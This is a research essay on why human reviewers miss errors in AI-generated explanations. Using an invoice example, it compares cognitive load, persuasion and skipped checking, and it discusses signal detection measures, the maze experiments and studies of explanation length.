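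Baum and colleagues related reviewers' working memory capacity to their performance, but this doesn't show that unneeded text uses up that capacity. They also found that reviews of small code changes were significantly more effective. However, a larger change contains more code to check, so this result can't separate the effect of surplus material from that of additional work.

A verdict can also go wrong in ways that a learning score doesn't capture. Suppose 5 invoices out of 100 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 95 times. A reviewer who reads the invoices and catches four of the five bad ones, but also rejects six good ones, is right only 93 times, yet most companies would prefer that reviewer. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, is 20% for the reviewer who reads and 100% for the one who approves everything.

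Researchers distinguish between sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, and acceptance bias, which is a general readiness to call outputs right. An overloaded reviewer might lose sensitivity, and might also give up and approve outputs or grow suspicious and reject them. Cognitive load theory predicts that overload lowers test scores, but it doesn't predict whether overloaded reviewers will lean toward approval or rejection.

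### Text that may be false

An AI explanation looks much like a worked example, a complete solution that teachers give to beginners. Chen and colleagues explain that worked examples reduce load because they give students the correct solution, so students can concentrate on a few steps instead of searching among many possible ones. A reviewer can't assume that the AI's solution is correct. Following the steps on the page is only part of the check, because the solution may be wrong in a step that the page leaves out.

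On the other hand, each additional statement can reveal a mistake by conflicting with something else. The long explanation contains the false sentence "The hours billed are in line with the contract." An editor would be right to cut it from a lesson, but it helps the reviewer because it appears near a quotation of the clause it contradicts. Together, the two sentences show that the system had access to the cap and still approved the invoice, which is a reason to recheck the other invoices it has approved.

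All of this depends on the reviewer noticing errors. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave people texts in which adjacent sentences contradicted each other and asked them to look for contradictions. Some readers found none and still rated their comprehension as high. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of three paragraphs than at the end of a shorter text. The result is very useful to a defender of the theory because these readers were checking the text, and more text still made them more likely to think they had understood it when they had not.

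Overload may not have been responsible. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many people missed contradictions even in brief paragraphs. Later, they often recalled only one of the conflicting statements, or neither, or they explained the conflict away. The study attributes the failures to readers trusting too much in their own overall interpretation or their prior beliefs. A reviewer who has just confirmed that 38 times $110 is $4,180 might similarly assume, on reaching clause 6, that the 35 hours must be an average over the year.

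*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* is also evidence against explaining missed errors by a shortage of capacity alone. People read fictional stories that contained factual errors. When the researchers slowed the presentation to give readers more time to spot the errors, readers repeated more of them in a later test of general knowledge. If readers had missed the errors because each sentence overloaded them, the extra time should have helped. Telling readers to mark whether each sentence contained an error did help. The researchers concluded that readers accept what they read in stories and need constant reminders to look for mistakes. People may read an invoice more sceptically than a story, though Glenberg's readers knew they were supposed to find contradictions and still missed some.

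Long explanations may therefore hide contradictions, as the defender expects, but perhaps because readers settle on an interpretation too early. If so, shortening the text would help less than making people judge it sentence by sentence. The short explanation of the invoice is still inadequate because it doesn't show the conflict between 38 and 35, which readers of the long one can find, although some will miss it.

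### Duties, deadlines and liabilities

Reviewers usually have other things to do. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. They are trying to get something done with the agent while also having to approve its actions, judge whether its choices are accurate and safe, and foresee the consequences. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret and override their outputs. The paper criticizes such frameworks because they barely address whether people can realistically do this at every decision.

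Duties like these affect how useful each sentence of an explanation is. If an auditor may later ask why the company paid, an explanation that quotes clause 6 is useful even to a reviewer who knows the clause by heart. If 60 invoices are waiting and payment is due by five o'clock, each extra sentence takes time that a student with a free afternoon could spare more easily than the reviewer. A reviewer who would be personally liable for the $330 will probably reject doubtful invoices more readily than one who mainly hears complaints about late payment. That changes acceptance bias, but it may not make the reviewer any better at telling good invoices from bad.

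Reviewers can also have a different goal from the one a designer has in mind. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents at work. Most were very experienced programmers, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer with this aim needs enough reassurance to move on, and a paragraph that would help someone check whether the code is right may seem like padding.

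These developers also did more than check finished work. They set limits for the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, and watched it run. Similarly, an invoice reviewer could tell the system at the outset that it must compare the hours with any cap. The reviewer would then read the explanation with a specific question in mind, whereas a student starting a new lesson often doesn't yet know what to look for.

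Defenders of the theory can treat duties and deadlines as additional goals, since Kalyuga and Plass already allow for goals that concern a learner's motivation and emotions in particular phases of an activity. This answer seems good enough for time pressure, because a deadline hardly makes limited working memory less of a problem. It is less convincing for liability. Two equally knowledgeable reviewers who read the same explanation face the same intrinsic and extraneous load, but the one who is responsible for the money may be the only one to open the contract. Predicting that difference requires an account of what motivates people, and working memory capacity adds little to such an account.

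Adding goals freely also brings back the problem with germane load. If every duty counts as a goal, the designer can defend the remark about design work by saying that an auditor might find it interesting. The classification is only informative if someone fixes the goals, including any record the reviewer must keep, before sorting the sentences.

### Reviewers who also have to learn

Some reviewers are also learners. Suppose the usual reviewer is on leave and is replaced by a colleague from marketing who has never seen an hourly contract and doesn't know that such contracts often contain a cap. The general rule about multiplying the hours and applying any cap, which the usual reviewer already knows, may be the most important sentence in the explanation for this colleague, because it gives them a reason to look for a cap. They need four of the eight sentences, one more than the experienced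 reviewer.

Unfortunately, the newcomer also struggles most with the surplus information. Chen and colleagues cite research in which novices considered irrelevant features of a problem, while people who knew the subject could focus on what was useful. An experienced reviewer will dismiss the remark about design work at a glance, but a newcomer may wonder whether design contracts have special rules. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, except that the newcomer has to learn and decide at the same time.

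The newcomer is also learning how to check from the system under review, which creates a danger that was absent from the classroom experiments. A student can have a bad teacher too, but nobody asks the student to use the teacher's lesson to find the teacher's errors. If the explanation had described the method as "multiply the hours by the agreed rate", without mentioning limits, the newcomer would have learned a method that is certain to miss the mistake. The wrong output would then seem to confirm the incomplete lesson.

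General carefulness probably won't protect the newcomer. Sweller and colleagues argue that people acquire general thinking skills without instruction and that attempts to teach these skills fail, so teaching should focus on subject knowledge. On this view, an hour on how contracts limit payment would help the newcomer more than a course on critical reading. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who hand a task to an AI system from the start may never acquire the knowledge they need to supervise the system. They warn that experts also rely too much on AI just outside their specialism, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

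Knowing a fact isn't always enough to notice an error either. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) describes readers who miss the error in a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, although they later show that they know it is the Pacific. The illusion is named after a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which people answer without objecting that it was Noah. So the newcomer may learn about caps and still overlook one the next day.

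After working with one system for months and checking several hundred invoices, a reviewer may have noticed that the system always multiplies correctly but sometimes ignores limits in the contract. This knowledge is a schema, and it lets the reviewer go straight to the contract's clauses. The reviewer is learning as well as reaching a verdict, so the theory fits this case much better.

Cognitive load theory suggests, by analogy, that this reviewer would learn a system's weaknesses best from a wide range of invoices with explanations that are easy to follow. Variety in practice problems raises load, because students have to work out what the problems have in common, but it can also improve their ability to handle new ones. Sweller and colleagues report experiments with geometry problems in which the benefit depended on the load students already carried. They expected variety to help students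 who were studying worked examples and hurt those who were solving conventional problems, and the results showed this interaction. This supports removing padding from explanations in order to help reviewers learn, and learning is where the theory has its evidence. It also supports keeping the steps in which mistakes show up, since a reviewer learns nothing about how the system goes wrong from an approval with no working.

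A good system gives reviewers few mistakes to learn from. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many Moses-type questions contained an error. People overlooked many of the errors, but caught more when errors were common. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer mostly learns that its outputs are right, and will probably be less alert to the one that is wrong. What the reviewer has learned can also go out of date. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the new version may apply every cap correctly but start misreading timesheets, while the reviewer is still checking the clauses.

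### The parts of the theory that carry over

The limit on working memory applies to reviewers as it does to learners, as long as the information is new to them. Element interactivity also applies, which fits the finding that working memory capacity matters for detecting defects that span separate places and hardly at all for detecting others. Schemas matter too, because which sentences are worth reading depends on what the reviewer already knows. Designers can still distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load if they first state the reviewer's goal.

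The sizes of the classroom effects don't carry over to checking an output. An average loss of a third of a standard deviation on a learning test can't be converted into a number of overpaid invoices. Advice that depends on the lesson being correct, or on removing the learner's goal, doesn't carry over either.

The premise about overload then needs to be narrowed to say that overload lowers a reviewer's sensitivity when the check requires combining several new facts. An experimenter could test this with the invoice. In the long explanation, the sentence with the 38 hours is next to the one with the 35-hour cap. Moving the remark about design work between them would keep the word count the same but should make reviewers more likely to miss the overpayment. Moving it to the end should do less harm. If only the total length mattered, and not the position of the remark, working memory would be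 a poor explanation for whatever harm long explanations do.

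## Overload, persuasion and skipped checking

Suppose 100 reviewers receive the long explanation of the supplier's invoice, and 40 of them approve the overpayment. According to the argument from cognitive load, they had too much to keep in mind and never compared the 38 hours with the 35-hour cap. But some of them may have seen both figures and taken eight confident sentences as a sign that the system had accounted for the cap. Others may have decided the text was too long to work through and approved the invoice without checking it.

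The argument's third premise is only about overload. A long explanation could also cause errors by persuading reviewers or by discouraging them from checking, and cognitive load theory explains neither. Kalyuga points out that counting wasted time and effort as cognitive load would turn cognitive load into a load on motivation. If reviewers approve bad invoices because checking is tedious, cutting the text may still be good advice, but overload is the wrong reason for it.

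### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

Measuring accuracy, the share of outputs a reviewer judges correctly, doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates two influences on accuracy: sensitivity and acceptance bias. In this theory, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs make a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer accepts every output whose impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages. Acceptance bias depends on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

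The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly everything or almost nothing.

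Acceptance bias uses the same two shares:

acceptance bias = ½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

A value of 0 means the reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong output as to reject a right one, and a positive value means they lean towards accepting. Many papers report this number with the sign reversed and call it the criterion.

A reviewer who accepts 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones when explanations are short has a d′ of 0.842 − (−0.524), or 1.37. The table uses made-up numbers to show two things that could happen when the explanations get longer. Persuasion makes the reviewer accept more outputs, both right and wrong, while overload makes them reject more right outputs and accept more wrong ones.

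| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | Acceptance bias | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 75% | 79% |
| Long, with persuasion | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | 0.60 | 72% | 86% |
| Long, with overload | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 65% | 69% |

Persuasion leaves d′ unchanged, apart from rounding. It lowers accuracy slightly when half the outputs are wrong, but raises it from 79% to about 86% when only one in ten is wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the persuaded reviewer rejects 90 right ones instead of 180, but accepts 47 wrong ones instead of 30. A company that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the longer explanations helped. The overloaded reviewer is only 69% accurate, but accepts 40 wrong outputs, fewer than the persuaded reviewer.

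In this example, persuasion lets through 17 more wrong outputs and avoids 90 needless rejections, so it does harm on balance if a wrong approval costs more than about five times as much as a needless rejection. That is probably the case with invoices, since a needless rejection might cost $20 of somebody's time, while approving the supplier's invoice costs $330.

Some reviewers are too suspicious of the AI, and persuasion would improve their decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people explanations when their trust in the AI is low. The hypothesis is that they will then reject fewer right answers, and that any increase in the wrong answers they accept will be smaller.

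### Explanations that persuade

There is good evidence that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions after seeing a language model's answer, with or without an explanation. When the answer came without sources, an explanation made participants more likely to give the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation, participants answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong.

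Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when it came without an explanation. One complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete", and another found them too hard to trust. These participants seem to have treated the presence of an explanation as evidence for the answer, whatever the explanation contained.

Even an explanation with no useful content may raise a reviewer's trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of a recommender system in which uninformative explanations raised trust nearly as much as real ones. The paper compares this result with a 1970s experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger use a photocopier when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". The closing summary of the invoice explanation, which says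 that the company should pay in full, also adds little information.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased agreement regardless of correctness. It also describes attempts to reduce this agreement, such as cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by delaying the explanation. These measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but did not make their reliance more appropriate. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that delays and similar devices also reduced acceptance of right answers. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in bias away from acceptance, the opposite direction from persuasion, with little gain in sensitivity.

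Most of this evidence compares an explanation with no explanation. Only experiments that vary the length can show whether 400 words persuade more than 40. Participants could also have agreed more with both right and wrong answers because they had stopped checking. *Adjust for Trust* describes earlier findings that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. Those people may have found the text convincing or too much trouble to examine.

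### When checking isn't worth the effort

Researchers often use the word "overreliance" for both persuasion and skipped checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines it as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or handing over a decision inappropriately. A reviewer can do the first even after an honest check, but the second means not checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to check an AI's answer, perhaps without being aware of it. In their cost-benefit account, a person can either engage with the task, by doing it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and mental effort, while relying takes almost none at the time but risks accepting a wrong answer. People tend to pick whichever option seems to offer the better trade-off.

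In money terms, a check is worth doing if

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose 5% of invoices are wrong, a check finds 70% of the errors, and each error costs $330. Checking an invoice then saves $11.55 on average. If the reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, a five-minute check is worth doing, but a fifteen-minute check costs more than it saves. A long explanation could therefore lead a sensible reviewer to skip the check because it would take too long, even if they could easily follow every sentence.

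This reasoning also explains differently why explanations had so often failed to reduce overreliance. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos discusses an earlier reading comprehension experiment. Participants could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by examining the AI's explanation, and both were equally hard. Many did neither, which did not surprise Vasconcelos.

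#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with a total of 731 online workers, who had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When the suggestion was wrong, the AI's route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the whole route would find the error. The main outcome was the false acceptance rate.

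In the first experiment, some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, though the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. In mazes of 50 by 50, it lowered the false acceptance rate and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is much easier than finding the way unaided.

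The second experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". In medium and hard mazes, participants accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlighted route. At every level of difficulty, they did no better with the directions than with the suggested exit alone.

In the third experiment, the researchers made errors easier to see. One version of the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall, and another changed colour there. None of the 15 people shown the colour-change version accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is exploratory and rests on roughly 45 decisions, since each person saw only about three wrong suggestions.

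The fourth experiment varied the benefit of checking by paying participants either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they stood to earn 50 cents.

In the last experiment, participants could see only the suggested exit and earn 100 credits, or also see an explanation and earn fewer. The offer changed after each choice until the two options were worth about the same to them. In the medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, or roughly two cents. They also gave up more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the account predicts.

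#### What the mazes can distinguish

Most of these results fit cognitive load theory just as well. Someone following "left, left, up, right" has to keep their place in the list while moving through the maze, which is the split-attention problem that Chandler and Sweller found in technical manuals. Highlighting the route removes this problem. A defender of the theory could say that the written directions overloaded people's working memory, and that no strategic choice was involved.

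The effect of the bonus is harder to explain by cognitive load. The larger payment reduced errors without making the mazes simpler or people's working memory bigger, so people who earned one cent must have had some capacity they weren't using. A defender of the theory can reply that people compensate for high load by trying harder, which Sweller and colleagues accept. If so, at least some of the errors at one cent came from a lack of effort, and the cost-benefit account is right about those.

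Participants given written directions did no worse than those shown only the suggested exit, which is a problem for all three mechanisms in their simplest form. Overloaded or persuaded participants should have done worse. Directions such as "left, up" aren't very persuasive, though, so the result is only weak evidence about fluent prose. The cost-benefit account explains the result most naturally, because people can ignore an explanation that is too much work. If a reviewer can compare the invoice with the contract in five minutes, a long explanation doesn't make that comparison any slower. On this account, a long explanation should be worse than a short one that makes checking easy, but no worse than none.

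Studies of personality give less support to the idea that errors come from unwillingness to think hard. If that were the cause, people who enjoy thinking should make fewer errors, or at least respond differently to explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured this trait, called need for cognition, and predicted that the effect of explanations on hard mazes would depend on it. They did not find this, though an exploratory analysis did find such an interaction for medium mazes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people high and low in the trait when they judged loan applications with AI help.

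Vasconcelos and colleagues also list several differences between their mazes and real work. The stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and the explanations always revealed the error to anyone who followed them. The invoice explanation that leaves out the cap would be easy to check but useless, so easily verified explanations help only if they include the step that went wrong.

#### Later evidence

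*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the same trade-off and cites evidence that people will wait longer for AI advice when a task is harder. But it concludes that limitations prevent the theory from being generalised to human-AI collaboration.

More recent work uses text, which is closer to what reviewers read. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people verify AI-generated answers. Some participants had only the source document, while others also had retrieved passages or an explanation from a language model. Participants relied on the AI more with the explanation than with the document alone, and less with the passages. When the answers were lists or summaries, which are harder to verify, the explanation again increased reliance. Accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone. The researchers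 suggest that people may have accepted the easy answer to avoid effort, though persuasion would produce the same pattern.

Skipped checking is easier to see in records of what people do on screen. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a language model whose responses contained planted falsehoods. People who let more of the falsehoods into their work tended to skip reading the task carefully at the start and to copy and paste whole sections, while those who let in fewer tended to read the task first and edit what they pasted.

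But Liu and colleagues also found a pattern that looks more like persuasion among participants who used more of the false information. These people hesitated over a response, asked the model follow-up questions, and then accepted the falsehood anyway. They made some effort to check, but did so by asking the model that had made the error. The study is correlational, and its time limits made participants need the model's help, so we can't use it to estimate how often either pattern occurs in ordinary reviewing.

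Reading an explanation can also make people more suspicious. In the fact-checking research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable. Overall, though, people who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. Both associations were fairly small.

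#### What skipping does to the numbers

Skipped checking lowers a reviewer's measured sensitivity (d′) and raises their acceptance bias, even if their ability to check hasn't changed. Suppose the reviewer who accepts 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones now approves a quarter of all outputs unread and checks the rest as well as before. They accept 0.25 + 0.75 × 80% = 85% of right outputs and 0.25 + 0.75 × 30% = 47.5% of wrong ones. Their d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.10, and their acceptance bias rises from 0.16 to 0.49.

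The false acceptance rate is almost the same as the persuaded reviewer's 47%. The only other difference is in the acceptance rates for correct outputs, 85% versus 90%, which a small experiment could easily miss. To identify the mechanism, a researcher also has to find out what reviewers did with the text.

Some skipping is reasonable. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that nobody can judge whether people rely too much on an automated system without first defining how much checking would be best. A reviewer who skips a fifteen-minute check worth $11.55 has saved the company money, even if the invoice turns out to be wrong. A reviewer can also skip the explanation but still do the check, by ignoring all eight sentences and opening the contract.

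### Measuring load

Researchers need to measure the load on working memory to show that a long explanation overloads people. The most popular measure is a rating of mental effort that Fred Paas introduced in 1992, on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) consists of six ratings, for mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. It can distinguish a hurried reviewer from a confused one, but education researchers seldom use it, according to de Jong's *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (2009).

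A secondary task measures load while it is happening. While doing their main work, participants might have to press a key whenever the screen's background changes colour. If they respond more slowly, the main work is presumably taking up more of their capacity. Researchers can also record heart rate and pupil size continuously, but the equipment is intrusive and the results are harder to interpret.

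Load ratings are easy to collect, but de Jong found serious problems with how researchers use them. Some studies ask about effort and others about difficulty, and the two can give opposite results. A given rating also has no fixed meaning. In one experiment, the group that learned best reported a load of about 3 out of 7, while in another the group that learned worst reported 2.5. He lists 14 studies in which groups performed differently without reporting different loads.

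None of these measures shows whether anyone was overloaded. Nobody knows what rating or reaction time corresponds to the limit of a person's working memory. Even if readers of a long explanation report more effort than readers of a short one, both groups might be well within their capacity. Reviewers also give most ratings at the end, for the whole task, whereas overload happens at a particular moment. A reviewer could be overloaded for ten seconds while comparing two clauses and still rate the invoice as easy.

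Low ratings of mental effort are also ambiguous. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each, with various forms of AI assistance. When the AI expressed high confidence, people relied on it more and reported less load, perhaps because they had stopped working through the applications themselves. A long explanation that puts reviewers off checking could likewise get a lower effort rating than a short one that makes them think. Cau and Spano note that research on human-AI decisions rarely measures load.

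Reading time helps distinguish overload, persuasion and skipped checking. A reviewer who approves an invoice ten seconds after opening a 400-word explanation hasn't read it, whatever effort they report. Long reading times are harder to interpret, because they could mean confusion or a careful comparison with the contract. Records of whether the reviewer opened the contract would help distinguish the two.

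De Jong also doubts that overload is common outside the laboratory. People with enough time can work through a task one part at a time and write down intermediate results, but experiments on cognitive load often prevent both. He points to the finding that students learn better from pictures with narration than from pictures with written text. This advantage appears mostly when the lesson runs at a fast, fixed pace, and several studies found none when students controlled the pace. Reviewers usually control theirs, unless they have a queue of other outputs to get through. A reviewer who has time and can take notes is therefore less likely to be overloaded than a student watching a short animation at a fixed pace.

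### The charge of circularity

Many experiments on cognitive load don't measure load. If one group scores lower on the test, the researchers conclude that its lesson imposed more extraneous (unnecessary) load, then use that load to explain the lower score. De Jong argues that this makes the theory "hard or even impossible to falsify". The theory still included germane load at the time, so theorists could attribute any improvement to germane load and any decline to extraneous load.

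Richard Mayer, who ran the experiments with lightning animations, had already admitted with colleagues in 2002 that direct measures would have made their argument more compelling. Mayer called the critique thought-provoking in his 2009 commentary on it, *Seeking a science of instruction*.

Cognitive load theorists stopped treating germane load as a separate type, which removed the easiest way to explain away a failed prediction. Their best reply to concerns about other after-the-fact explanations is to estimate load before the experiment by counting interacting elements, as Chen and colleagues do for 3x = 9. They count 28 elements for a beginner solving a/b = c for a.

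This count produces testable predictions. In four experiments from 1994 on learning to use computer programs, Sweller and Chandler counted the interacting elements facing a novice. Split attention and redundant text did substantial harm when the count was high and none when it was low. If redundant text had been just as harmful with a low count, they could not have attributed the harm to overload.

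Counting the elements involves judgement, however. Chen and colleagues count four interacting elements in memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram, but only one in memorising the much longer formula for sin(A + B), because its parts can be learned separately. They defend rough counts by pointing out that most experiments compare conditions with very different counts, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 28 or 20 if the other condition has only one element.

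Interacting elements are harder to count in prose. Chen and colleagues find at least 16 in a paragraph about a rare genetic syndrome, but several of these are listed symptoms, such as motor difficulties and distinctive facial features. A student could apparently learn these one at a time, like the vocabulary items the theory treats as low in load. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics. AI explanations are mostly prose, so an experimenter would do better to compare two obviously different checks, such as recognising a wrong account number and combining six clauses of a contract.

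The reply therefore works in principle if someone does the counting in advance. A study that only finds more errors with longer explanations, and attributes them to overload, is open to de Jong's objection. The cost-benefit account has the same problem if researchers infer from a wrong answer that checking must have seemed too much effort, because they are then using the result to explain itself. The bonus experiment avoids this because the researchers set the payments beforehand.

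### Telling the mechanisms apart

Making a check harder may both overload people more and make them more tempted to skip it, so a rise in errors doesn't show which is the cause. In the first maze experiment, participants who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, and either mechanism could explain that. Paying people more to be right is a better test, since it should reduce skipping more than overload. Another better test is to move the remark about design work so that it sits between the 38 hours and the 35-hour cap, which should increase overload without making the text look longer or more impressive.

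An experimenter who records reading time, effort and decisions can compare them with the predictions in this table. Longer texts take longer to read, so the reading time predictions are relative to text length.

| Mechanism | Sensitivity | Acceptance bias | Reading time for the length | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Falls, mainly when the check combines many new facts | No fixed direction | Normal or long, with rereading | High |
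| Persuasion | Little change | Rises | Normal, with little time spent on the contract or other evidence | Low to moderate |
| Skipped checking | Falls, because the reviewer approves some outputs without a check | Rises | Short | Low |

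## Experiments on the length of AI explanations

Overload, persuasion and skipped checking would affect sensitivity, acceptance bias, reading time and effort differently. The main experiments on the length of AI explanations each measured only some of these, so none is enough alone to identify the mechanism. Together they give good evidence that longer text makes people more confident in an AI's answer, but weak evidence that it makes them miss more errors.

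Researchers were studying the size of explanations before language models began writing them. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules and made the sets longer or added new intermediate concepts. New concepts slowed people down more than extra length did, as we would expect if element interactivity matters more than word count. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see the model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, and the researchers suspected information overload. In *How Level of Explanation Detail Affects Human Performance in Interpretable Intelligent Systems* (2021), Linder and colleagues compared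 levels of detail in a system that checked news statements. More detail helped people understand the system but took more of their time and attention.

Rules and lists of variables are very different from the fluent paragraphs that language models write, which can persuade readers as well as add to their cognitive load.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of written explanations. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two models had answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, and a third had answered trivia questions.

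The shortest explanations had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words. No participant saw the same question twice, but across participants the same questions appeared at every length, so the hard questions could not be concentrated at one length.

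Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons at all. To find out whether they could also tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one of the right answers and one of the wrong answers at random. AUC is the chance that the participant gave the right one the higher probability:

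AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher probability ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Suppose a participant's confidence estimates are 90% and 70% for two right answers, and 80% and 60% for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations added five points to every estimate, the AUC would still be 0.75. Like d′, it measures sensitivity and isn't affected by a general rise in confidence. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

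The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.14 and 0.25, so participants did little better than guessing at either length. The Bayes factor for the difference was 0.23, which means the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one.

Higher confidence with unchanged sensitivity is what we would expect from persuasion. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the text superficially and took its length as a sign of accuracy. They also cite research in which people found longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive even when the information was the same.

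The result is much weaker evidence against overload. Most participants didn't know the subjects and had nothing to check the explanations against. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones after nine words of explanation, so overload from longer explanations could hardly reduce that ability further. Explanations of every length also contained a misleading cue, because the researchers made the models sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure regardless of their actual confidence.

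The long explanations also contained more arguments, because the researchers got the short ones by telling the models to use as few words as possible. Better-sounding arguments can raise acceptance by themselves. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the text was. When it was more persuasive, people relied more on the AI's predictions, largely on the wrong ones, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

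The three models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. They got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. Explanations from current models may be more persuasive, and a reviewer who has learned that a system is nearly always right has better reason to believe its explanations. The experiment therefore shows that length can raise confidence, but not by how much with today's models.

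*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern for explanations that go beyond plain text. Participants received advice from an AI that drew on more than one kind of data and was right 75% of the time. The plainest display gave a single combined recommendation, while the fullest split the advice up by type of data and added explanations. Participants accepted 67.8% of the right advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the fullest, but their acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The d′ calculated from these shares rose only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38, while acceptance bias rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The researchers likewise concluded that the displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

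### Catching wrong outputs

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's responses were correct, which is closer to a reviewer's job than estimating a probability. The 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration, and most regularly analysed information or made decisions at work. Each judged 15 responses from GPT-5 to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. A typical question gives a short statement and asks whether it depends on a certain assumption. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion.

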